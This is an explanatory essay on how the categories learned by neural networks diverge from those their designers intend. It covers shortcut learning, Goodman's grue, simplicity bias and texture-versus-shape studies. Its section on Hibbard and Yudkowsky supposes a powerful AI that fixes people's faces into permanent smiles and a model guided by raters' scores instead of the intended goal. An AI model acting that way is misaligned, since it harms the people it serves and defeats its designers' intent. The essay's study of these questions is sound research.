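# Divergence between the categories machines learn and the categories their designers intend

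## What is a learned category, and how can it differ from the intended one?

A category, such as "smile", "cow", "spam" or "pneumonia", is a way of sorting cases into those that belong and those that do not, sometimes by degree. Programmers once wrote the rules for this sorting themselves. In machine learning, designers instead supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. The system then sorts new cases by itself, but the procedure does not guarantee that it will sort them as the designers would. The intended category is how the designers want cases sorted, including cases they have not yet seen, and the learned category is how the trained system actually sorts them. The two can agree on nearly every case in a test and still differ on cases the system meets in use.

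### How a network learns to sort

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) describe a program they trained at Google to detect whether the face in a photograph is smiling, so that they could study its errors. They trained it on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, each with forty true-or-false labels, including "smiling". The detector is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The network takes in pixel values and produces a score between 0 and 1, and the team counted 0.5 or more as "smiling".

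LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, describe how training sets the weights. The procedure runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then computes whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with new batches until the average error stops falling. Throughout training, the network receives only images and labels, with no definition of a smile. The designers then test it on images that were not used in training.

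Language models and agents acquire their categories by the same kind of adjustment, in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages. In pre-training, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. They then refine it, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The rewards may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from checking the answer. Like a label, a reward marks some outputs as wanted and others as unwanted, and it can mark them wrongly.

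### Regions and directions

Each layer between input and output turns the image into a new list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Read as coordinates, the numbers place each image at a point in a space, where two images can be near each other or far apart. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second detects small arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and whole objects. A property that a network encodes and uses in this way is called a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the word is hard to define and uses it broadly, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network.

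A category can appear in this space as a region. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether these regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two representations, fed these through the remaining layers and counted how many were still assigned to that class. This measure and a second one, which follows chains of neighbouring data points, showed approximate convexity in models of images, audio, text, human movement and medical images. The last step of an ordinary classifier divides the final layer into convex regions by construction, so the finding is informative only for the earlier layers. Convexity helps a system extend a category to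 in-between cases, but a convex region may still not match the category the designers intended.

A network can also represent a category as a direction. Denton and colleagues used a second network that generates an artificial face from a list of 128 numbers, *z*. They collected the lists for faces with and without heavy makeup, keeping smiles equally common in both groups, and found the flat boundary that best separated them. If *d* is the direction at right angles to that boundary, the face generated from *z* + λ*d* wears more makeup as λ rises above zero and less as it falls below. The idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features work this way "almost certainly false" for the networks behind current language models, but says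 that directions approximate some of the features people can interpret.

### What psychologists mean by a category

Human categories are neither sharp nor uniform, so a learned category can't simply be checked against them. According to *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba textbook chapter by the psychologist Gregory Murphy, for most familiar categories nobody has found the kind of definition the traditional view assumes: features that every member must have and that together suffice for membership. A dog that has lost a leg or its bark, for example, is still a dog. When James Hampton asked people in 1979 which things were kitchen utensils, sinks were barely included and sponges barely excluded, with no obvious break between members and non-members. In another experiment, people judged the same items twice, two weeks apart, and changed their answers on borderline cases up to 22 per cent of the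 time.

According to prototype theory, people carry a summary of each category, a list of features weighted by how common they are among its members. A robin matches the summary for "bird" well and a penguin matches it badly, which is why robins seem more typical, though both are certainly birds. According to exemplar theory, people instead compare a new object with remembered examples, add up the similarities for each category and choose the category with the highest total. Exemplar theory has done better in most experimental comparisons, but these usually had people study a few items repeatedly, which is not how people learn everyday categories. Many researchers now think that people use both summaries and remembered examples, along with some explicit rules.

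Both accounts have a natural geometric reading. Tětková and colleagues note that if a system assigns each point to the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex. This spatial picture is useful, but it is not the only one. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2026) counts similarity as one of four mathematical approaches to concepts, along with abstraction, function and invariance.

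People also differ from each other. Birdwatchers say "sparrow" where others say "bird". North Americans tend to name natural things with words like "tree" and "fish", while people in less industrialised societies more often use words like "elm" and "trout". These are differences in how specifically people prefer to name things, and they do not show that people would disagree about whether an elm is a tree. Murphy is rightly cautious about larger claims of cultural difference, since chairs, dogs and parties seem to be categories nearly everywhere. Still, "the human category" is a simplification that stands for either an average over some group of people or the habits of whichever group supplied the labels.

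### Four categories in one smile detector

Denton and colleagues intended their detector to find a facial expression, which they distinguished from happiness because a smile may or may not signal happiness. That expression is the intended category. The labelled category is what the training labels actually record. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label 1,000 CelebA images independently. They disagreed about eyeglasses in 3 images, all of them with the glasses pushed up on the head, and about smiling in 141. Two annotators are few, and disagreement is not the same as error, but the result shows that "smiling" depends a good deal on the annotator's judgement. CelebA's original labels are also inconsistent. Among 5,068 pairs of images showing the same face twice, 196 pairs have contradictory labels for smiling. The cause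 is unknown, because CelebA's creators reported only that a professional labelling company did the work.

Those contradictory pairs also show that the learned category need not match the labelled one. A detector that responded only to the face would contradict one label in each pair, and would be better for doing so. Other differences make a detector worse. Denton and colleagues' detector agreed with the labels on 89.3 per cent of images, but it wrongly reported a smile in 19.0 per cent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup, compared with 12.3 per cent of those without. It also missed fewer real smiles on faces with makeup. Makeup, or something associated with it, seems to raise the detector's smile score.

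Error rates alone are not enough to tell which, since faces with makeup may differ in other ways and the labels are noisy. The team therefore used the dial described above. Edits to makeup, hair or apparent age could flip the output while the mouth looked almost the same. This is better evidence, but adding makeup often changed the hairstyle too, and only the researchers checked that the expressions had stayed constant. It is safe to conclude that the learned category depends on more than the shape of a smile, but harder to say how much of the effect is due to makeup itself.

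Perfect labels would not remove the gap between learned and intended category either. Labels cover the photographs that someone labelled, and the intended category covers everything else as well: a newborn, a face in pain, a mask, a drawing. (In one well-known thought experiment, a machine that is supposed to make people smile fills the world with tiny smiley faces.)

The guiding category is the one that steers what a system does. For a bare detector, whose only behaviour is its output, this is just the learned category. A camera that decides by itself when to take a picture could be trained on which pictures its users kept. Its network may well encode smiles, so that a researcher could detect them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, but the shutter may still respond to open eyes. Being able to read a concept out of a network therefore doesn't show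 that the concept affects what the system does. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related technical point that even where a probe separates the classes, there may be no consistent direction along which one could manipulate the concept.

The category that guides the camera can also differ from the labelled one. The reward recorded which pictures people kept, but the camera may have learned to respond to something that merely correlates with keeping, such as a face in the middle of the frame. The owner wanted pictures of smiles, so the gap that matters to them is between the intended category and the guiding one. Neither clean labels nor a representation in which smiles are easy to find closes that gap.

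### Shortcuts, shifts and biases

When several rules fit the training data, a network can learn one its designers did not intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort by position.

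Position was a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended category. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers wanted. If they had wanted to detect position, shape would have been the shortcut. Moving the shapes produced a distribution shift, a difference between the cases seen in training and those encountered in use. A distribution shift also occurs when a smile detector trained on celebrities is used in a hospital ward.

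The network learned to use position rather than shape because of its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one rule over others that fit the same examples. A network's design is part of its inductive bias. The network in the experiment connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned this shortcut.

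### Four forms of divergence

A learned category can differ from the intended one in four ways, and a single system may show several at once. The smile examples here are hypothetical.

- The two agree on ordinary cases but draw the boundary differently elsewhere: a detector matches people on press photographs and then accepts a grimace of pain.
- They share a boundary but differ over what is typical: people and detector accept the same faces, but the detector gives its highest scores to faint smiles and people think first of a broad grin.
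- The machine draws distinctions that people do not: two portraits look identical, and a fine pixel pattern puts them on opposite sides. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks do pick up patterns almost invisible to the human eye.
- The machine merges what people keep apart: a simple classifier working on raw pixels cannot tell a white wolf from a Samoyed, a wolf-like white dog, in the same pose against a similar background, as LeCun and colleagues point out.

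An ordinary accuracy score is a poor way to find most of these differences. Testing on more celebrity portraits will not expose a boundary that is wrong for faces in pain, and yes-or-no answers cannot reveal a disagreement about which smile is the best example. To catch a distinction that the machine adds or loses, a tester has to deliberately choose some pairs that people cannot tell apart and some that they never confuse, then check whether the machine separates the items in each pair.

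## Why do training examples not settle which category is learned?

More pictures in the same layout would not have taught the stars-and-moons network to sort by shape, because sorting by position would have fitted those pictures too. Any finite set of examples fits many categories that differ on cases outside the set. The best-known version of this argument comes from philosophy and is about emeralds.

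### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published this problem in 1954, using the invented word "grue". As Chart (1997) defines it in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before 1 January 2000, or blue and first observed on or after that date. Every emerald examined by the end of 1999 was therefore both green and grue. That evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for the next emerald found. Chart warns against the common misstatement that grue things turn from green to blue at the date. In Goodman's version, no stone changes colour. The hypotheses differ only in how they classify unobserved stones, just as two classifiers can agree on every training image but label new images differently.

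Explaining what is wrong with "grue" is surprisingly hard. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers several attempts, including a ban on words whose definitions refer to a time or place and an appeal to natural properties. Which words the ban excludes depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before 2000 and green if first observed later. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before 2000 and bleen if first observed later, so for them the ban would exclude "green".

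Goodman's own answer was that people project "green" rather than "grue" onto new cases because "green" is entrenched, meaning that they have a long record of projecting it successfully. Dorst (2014) says in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that philosophers have paid this answer surprisingly little attention. Even if it works for people, it explains little about a network that starts from random weights and a folder of photographs, because such a network has no record of using words.

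### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that human happiness would reward them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than any person, and a molecular smiley would certainly not fool it.

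Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Magical Categories* that Hibbard had confused telling two images apart with deciding whether they belong in the same category. A program can do the first just by comparing pixels. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. A category that includes molecular smileys fits these examples exactly as well as one that excludes them. Nothing in an image's pixels marks it as a positive example, because it is positive only relative to some category. Better perception therefore does not solve the problem, since a machine may be able to tell a molecular smiley from a face and still classify the smiley as a smile.

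*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, shows that the number of rival categories is enormous. With *n* yes-or-no properties there are 2ⁿ possible objects, and since a category can include or exclude each object independently, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible categories. With forty properties there are over a trillion objects, and a learner that treated every category as equally likely would have to see every object to know where the boundary lay. A learner could instead consider only categories that require particular values for some properties and ignore the rest. If each example then rules out about half of the remaining candidates, 64 examples are enough, provided that the right category is among those it considers. The essay concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias".

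Yudkowsky also goes beyond Goodman, arguing that when people use "smile" to say what a machine should bring about, the boundary depends on their values, including moral reasoning they have not yet done. He compares the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long dispute. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support and the question would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. We know which category we mean by "emerald", but here the designers have not settled the intended category, so no number of their old labels could specify it.

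### The tank story

Yudkowsky also tells a story for which he could find no source. In it, researchers working for the US Army train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. The pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the pictures without tanks on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

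This probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected printed versions going back to 1992 and found that they disagree about almost every detail, including whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the network had relied on cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a primary source. The closest real research that Gwern found is a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall, who used an early layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. They reported no such failure, and their group's image processing removed overall brightness anyway. The story may have started with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had suggested after a talk on detecting tanks that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No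 one appears to have confirmed his suggestion.

Gwern's account of how Fredkin's suggestion grew into a disaster at the Pentagon is conjecture, but a long search has found no original for the story, which is good reason to stop citing it as fact. Gwern also thinks that this exact failure would be unlikely with modern methods. Developers commonly standardise the brightness of their images, train on randomly brightened and darkened copies, and start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection. That seems right, though random brightening works because somebody already suspected that brightness might be a problem. The next section covers measured shortcuts, which are better evidence of how often networks go wrong than the legend is. The story is still useful as a logical puzzle that can be worked through completely on a small scale.

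### Sixteen pictures

If pictures are described only by whether they have a tank, a cloudy sky, trees and a road, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into members and non-members of a category. The training set consists of the four pictures with both a tank and a cloudy sky, labeled "yes", and the four with neither, labeled "no".

A category that fits these labels must include the first four pictures and exclude the other four, but it can include or exclude any of the eight unseen pictures. So 2⁸ = 256 categories still fit. Each unseen picture, such as a tank on a road in bright sunshine, is included in exactly 128 of them and excluded from the other 128. The training set has ruled out 65,280 categories, but a learner that gave every remaining category an equal vote could still only guess how to label an unseen picture.

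We cannot predict from the count whether a trained system will get the sunny tank right or wrong. If a real system does better or worse than a coin toss on unseen pictures, its inductive bias must be the reason.

Suppose, then, that the learner considers only categories defined by required or forbidden features. Each of the four features can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3⁴ = 81 categories. A category that fits the labels must ignore trees and road, because the positive examples include pictures with and without each. It can't forbid tanks or clouds, because every positive example has both, and it must require at least one of them to exclude the negative examples. The three remaining categories classify the unseen pictures as follows.

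| Category | Tank in sunshine (4 pictures) | Clouds but no tank (4 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | yes | no |
| Cloudy | no | yes |
| Tank and cloudy | no | no |

The restriction has cut 256 candidates to three, but their answers still differ on all eight unseen pictures. Using the majority answer is worse in one way, because it is always "no" and the learner would miss every tank in sunshine. Preferring the shortest definition removes "tank and cloudy", which mentions two features, but leaves a tie between "tank", the category the army wants, and "cloudy".

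A single picture of a tank in sunshine, labelled "yes", would break the tie by eliminating every candidate except "tank". A million more pictures of tanks under cloud would not eliminate any. The sunny picture is enough only because the candidates are restricted to 81 categories. Without that restriction, it would reduce 256 candidates to 128 and leave the labels of the other seven pictures undetermined.

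The effect of the restriction also depends on the vocabulary used to describe the pictures. Suppose we replace the feature "tank" with "matched", meaning that tank and clouds are both present or both absent. The sixteen pictures are the same as before, and there are again 81 categories of required and forbidden features. But every training picture is matched, and only two categories now fit: "cloudy", and "cloudy and matched", which is the old "tank and cloudy" under another name. The intended category, "tank", is no longer among the 81, because in this vocabulary it must be defined as "cloudy and matched, or neither cloudy nor matched", which is as contrived as the definition of grue is in ours.

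### Which categories do networks favour?

Neural networks are not given a list of permitted categories, and a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that their design does not limit them to sensible ones either. The researchers replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and common networks still fitted them almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also classified new images well. These networks can therefore fit nearly any labelling of their training images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that when such networks classify new images well, something in the training procedure must have selected a good fit from among very many bad ones.

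The sixteen pictures show how a training procedure can have a bias that nobody wrote into it. Suppose a very simple system scores each picture by a weighted sum of its features, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. All weights start at zero, and training pushes the score towards +1 for "yes" pictures and −1 for "no" pictures. Since "tank" and "cloudy" have the same value in every training picture, every correction changes their weights by the same amount. Both weights end at ½, while the weights for trees and road end at zero. A tank in sunshine then scores ½ − ½ = 0, exactly on the boundary, and the other unseen pictures also score 0.

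If "cloudy" is instead coded as +3 and "sunny" as −3, with nothing else changed, each correction moves the cloud weight three times as far as the tank weight, so training ends with weights of 0.1 for tanks and 0.3 for clouds. A tank in sunshine then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, a confident "no". The change of units alone has made the system a cloud detector. In both versions, training finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Zhang's group proved this tendency for linear models in general. In a real photograph, the weather changes the brightness of thousands of pixels and a camouflaged tank changes few, so one would expect training to favour the weather there too.

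*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the evidence for deep networks, which is mostly experimental and points to a strong preference for simple functions, known as simplicity bias. When researchers set a network's weights at random, without training, the resulting functions are far from a random draw and tend to be structured and compressible. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found that the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. When they changed the set-up so that the networks behaved more chaotically, the bias weakened and the networks generalised worse. This suggests that the bias contributes to the networks' success and does not merely accompany it.

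Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it is too quick to conclude that networks succeed because they apply Occam's razor. Classical learning theory does contain a theorem linking simplicity to good performance on new cases, but it concerns the simplicity of the whole set of categories that a learner considers. A learner restricted to 81 categories gets the same guarantee whether those are 81 neat definitions or 81 arbitrary lists. The guarantee also covers only new cases of the kind seen in training, so it doesn't help with tanks in sunshine. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the individual function that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this, and they point out that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, as "matched" illustrates. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which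 connects small weights with short programs, acknowledges the same limitation, since one could choose the programming language to suit any measure of simplicity on finite data.

Simplicity bias may work well for some problems and badly for others. Teney and colleagues (2025), cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, found that the bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

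Researchers also disagree about which notion of simplicity describes what networks do. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues study yes-or-no inputs when part of the range is missing from training, as with the sunny tanks above. They propose that learners settle on the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. Applied to the sixteen pictures, this rule gives the same half-and-half score as the small calculation. But in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe found that the rule can fail when inputs take more than two values and the designers encode them as integers.

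*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a case in which a network did not learn the polynomial of lowest degree that fit its training data, even though the inputs were yes-or-no. The researchers trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to determine whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the lowest-degree polynomial ignores them. The trained network took them into account and scored 100 per cent on inputs with zeros there. The researchers had predicted this from a different measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program in a small language designed around operations that Transformers perform easily. In that language, "check every bit" is a shorter program than "check the first fifteen". This simplicity bias led the network to the intended category on cases that the training data left open,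 but it would have led it to the wrong category if the designers had meant only the first fifteen bits.

### When does more data change the choice?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea into a prediction about particular cues. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Using a rule *p* on *N* examples costs *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*), where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions waste. Compare a cheap shortcut *s* with a more complicated but more accurate rule *r*. The learner should switch from *s* to *r* when the number of examples passes

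*N*\* = (*L*(*r*) − *L*(*s*)) / (*D*(*s*) − *D*(*r*)).

They tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into those below five and those above. The digit's colour also partly predicted the label, and so did small watermarks at the edge of the image, which the network could exploit only by memorising many patterns. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, they switched from shape to the watermarks as the data grew. Across settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

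More data can therefore remove one shortcut and make another more likely. The formula also applies to the tank story. If clouds and tanks predict the training labels equally well, *D*(*s*) and *D*(*r*) are equal and the denominator is zero, so the learner never switches from the simpler rule, however much data it gets.

The correlation is impressive, but it comes from one artificial task with cues that the researchers had planted. They measured a rule's complexity by how many examples a network needed to learn it when no other cue was informative. This avoids having to choose a language for describing rules, but it means that "simple" here only means "easy for this kind of network to learn". The method also can't be applied to a cue that nobody has thought of.

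### Do language models refute the argument?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks later developments have undermined Yudkowsky's essay "Magical Categories". Some sixteen years after it appeared, he bet that a language model would not mistake molecular smiley faces for what people want, then tested one and reported that it answered correctly. He concluded that counting arguments against good generalisation are wrong or at least irrelevant, and that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias. Another reader had noticed that the essay ridicules the idea of teaching a network chess from winning and losing sequences of moves, and that networks have since learned to play from records of games. Turner counted this against the essay too.

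Turner is right about counting, because the 256 categories that survive in the sixteen-picture example are evenly split and so give no grounds for expecting failure. But Yudkowsky did not rest his case on the count alone. He wrote that the category a machine learns depends on how it performs induction, and a language model that gets smileys right is an example of this. Turner's test does count against the essay's confident claim that training on human examples could not convey a category like this one.

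It is less clear how much this answer weakens the argument. It came from asking one model one question, and the model had much more to learn from than the labelled faces and voices given to Hibbard's machine. It had learned from a vast amount of text in which people use the word "smile" and say what they do and don't want. In Goodman's terms, it had access to the record of use that makes "green" entrenched and "grue" not. Marty and colleagues suggest that such preparation also helps because a network that has already learned a complicated distinction can adopt it later with little extra difficulty. The text very probably included discussions of molecular smiley faces too, so the question did not test the model on an unfamiliar case. A harder test would use borderline cases that nobody has written about. Turner's optimism would also have a firmer basis than one correct answer if different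 systems tend to converge on the same categories, a possibility that a later section considers.

The main reply to Turner is that a model can know a category without being guided by it. If a language model trained partly on human ratings were guided by the category "whatever raters score highly", it would still answer the smiley question correctly, because raters like correct answers. Yudkowsky's view and Turner's both predict that answer, so it doesn't favor either one. Turner, however, has long doubted that this kind of training produces systems that pursue high scores as a goal.

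The two sides have established different things, so I would not call the dispute a draw. Turner's test shows that a trained system can classify at least one notorious case as people would, and that this classification guides what it says when someone asks. The rejoinder shows that the same classification need not guide what the system does when it acts on its own, but it gives no evidence that some other category guides those actions instead. Showing that takes experiments on what systems do, which come later. Yudkowsky's essay already describes a machine that would pass Turner's test. It has learned exactly which human expressions are smiles, and once it is powerful enough, it fixes people's faces in a permanent smile because its designers told it to produce smiles.

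## Which unintended cues do trained classifiers rely on?

Researchers can find out which cue a classifier uses by making images in which the cues indicate different categories, as the stars-and-moons experiment did by moving the shapes. This is harder with photographs, because a cat's outline and its fur normally appear together. The best-known attempt to separate them used pictures of cats with elephant skin.

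### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or mainly by texture, the repeating surface pattern of fur, skin or metal. Many researchers had thought that networks use shape, which they build up from edges and parts. The study used four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, which also appears in many later studies. All four were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes.

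The team began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures. The textures were patches of skin or fur for animals and, for many manufactured things, crowds of the same object. The team kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined the two sets by style transfer, which uses the internal numbers of a trained network to describe an image in two ways. One description records which features occur where, and the other records which features tend to occur together, regardless of place. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches, for example, a photograph of a cat on the first description and a picture of elephant skin on the second. This gave 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different categories.

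People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula for the resulting score:

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ),

where *n*ₛ counts the answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ those that match the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 22.1 per cent. The other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. "Texture bias" therefore meant that when a network named one of the two categories in the image, it usually named the one that supplied the texture. The score leaves out answers that matched neither, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for people and networks alike.

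One reason networks prefer texture is that they need little else to predict the ImageNet labels. The team tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use windows of 9 by 9 pixels and had no information about how the windows fitted together. It still had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the ordinary version. The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On the repainted pictures, the small-window network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0 per cent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0 per cent, and its shape bias was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when the same design was trained on the original pictures. The preference for texture therefore can't come from the design alone.

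### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the field was misled by test images that combined one category's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. The added texture often brought colour and parts of an outline with it, so a classifier that chose the texture's category could have been responding to either of those. Style transfer also spread the texture across the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. Finally, human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

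A network can prefer a cue without depending on it. It might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, because there is more texture, yet still do well on ordinary photographs without it. Measuring dependence requires removing the cue and seeing how much accuracy the network loses.

For this they altered 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, in four ways. They smoothed away fine surface detail to weaken texture, and converted the pictures to greyscale to remove colour. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, the overall arrangement of an object. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph. This time participants chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not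 clear". The table shows the accuracy that people and networks retained, as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ConvNeXtV2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Global shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
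| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 64.7 | 75.8 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, and came closest to the human results overall.

A standard ResNet-50 retained only 27.6 per cent of its accuracy when the pieces of each image were shuffled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it recognises only textures. Shuffling a picture of a cat leaves nearly all of the fur visible, so a pure texture detector should lose little accuracy. The network evidently needs contours and parts larger than a patch of fur but smaller than a whole cat.

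The title of the paper still claims too much, because the alterations were not equally strong. The team measured that this kind of smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. Removing all the texture might reduce a network's accuracy by far more than a fifth. Shuffling also adds straight edges that no ordinary photograph has, and these alone could lower a network's accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling adds block-like structures. Their results do show that these networks rely heavily on local shape, but the networks may rely heavily on texture too.

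The two ResNet-50 columns show the same architecture trained in different ways, and the modern training more than doubled the accuracy retained without local shape. Some of the gain may arise because modern training often includes pictures with missing patches, which resemble the test. Even so, this comparison and the repainted ImageNet results are evidence against the claim in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) that texture bias is rooted in the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data will not cure it. The claim is better supported for outlines, which even recent networks handle badly.

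### A butterfly full of crosses

In September 2026 news organisations reported a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues at New York University. The researchers compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were solid black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, no network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever only the silhouette was available.

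In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the animals easily, but most of the networks could not. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports that they mistook cats and butterflies for crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

This is mostly compatible with Burgert and colleagues' finding that networks depend on shape, because the two teams meant different things by the word. The crosses are small local forms, and Burgert's team found that a standard network depends most on local forms. Their experiment tested whether viewers need the outline, rather than whether it is enough on its own, as the silhouettes did. Disrupting the global arrangement did the network comparatively little harm, as one would expect if it made little use of the outline. People also lost little, because they can rely on other cues when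 the outline is missing, even though they can use the outline when it is all they have.

Some disagreement remains over models trained on images and text together. In Burgert's experiment, CLIP did almost as well as people after the 6-by-6 shuffle. In the *iScience* study, according to dpa-AFX, such models were more human-like overall but lost their advantage when the overall form was disrupted or had to be judged on its own. The studies used different images and different sets of models, so neither result refutes the other. But CLIP's good score on shuffled photographs is weak evidence that it would recognise a silhouette.

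Older experiments had already found this weakness. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested a trained network on silhouettes. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* reports that when they added tiny serrations to the edges of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly, the networks' accuracy fell below chance, while people were unaffected. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes so that the local features survived but no longer fitted together. This made recognition harder for people but not for the networks, which suggests that the networks had not been using the arrangement of the features.

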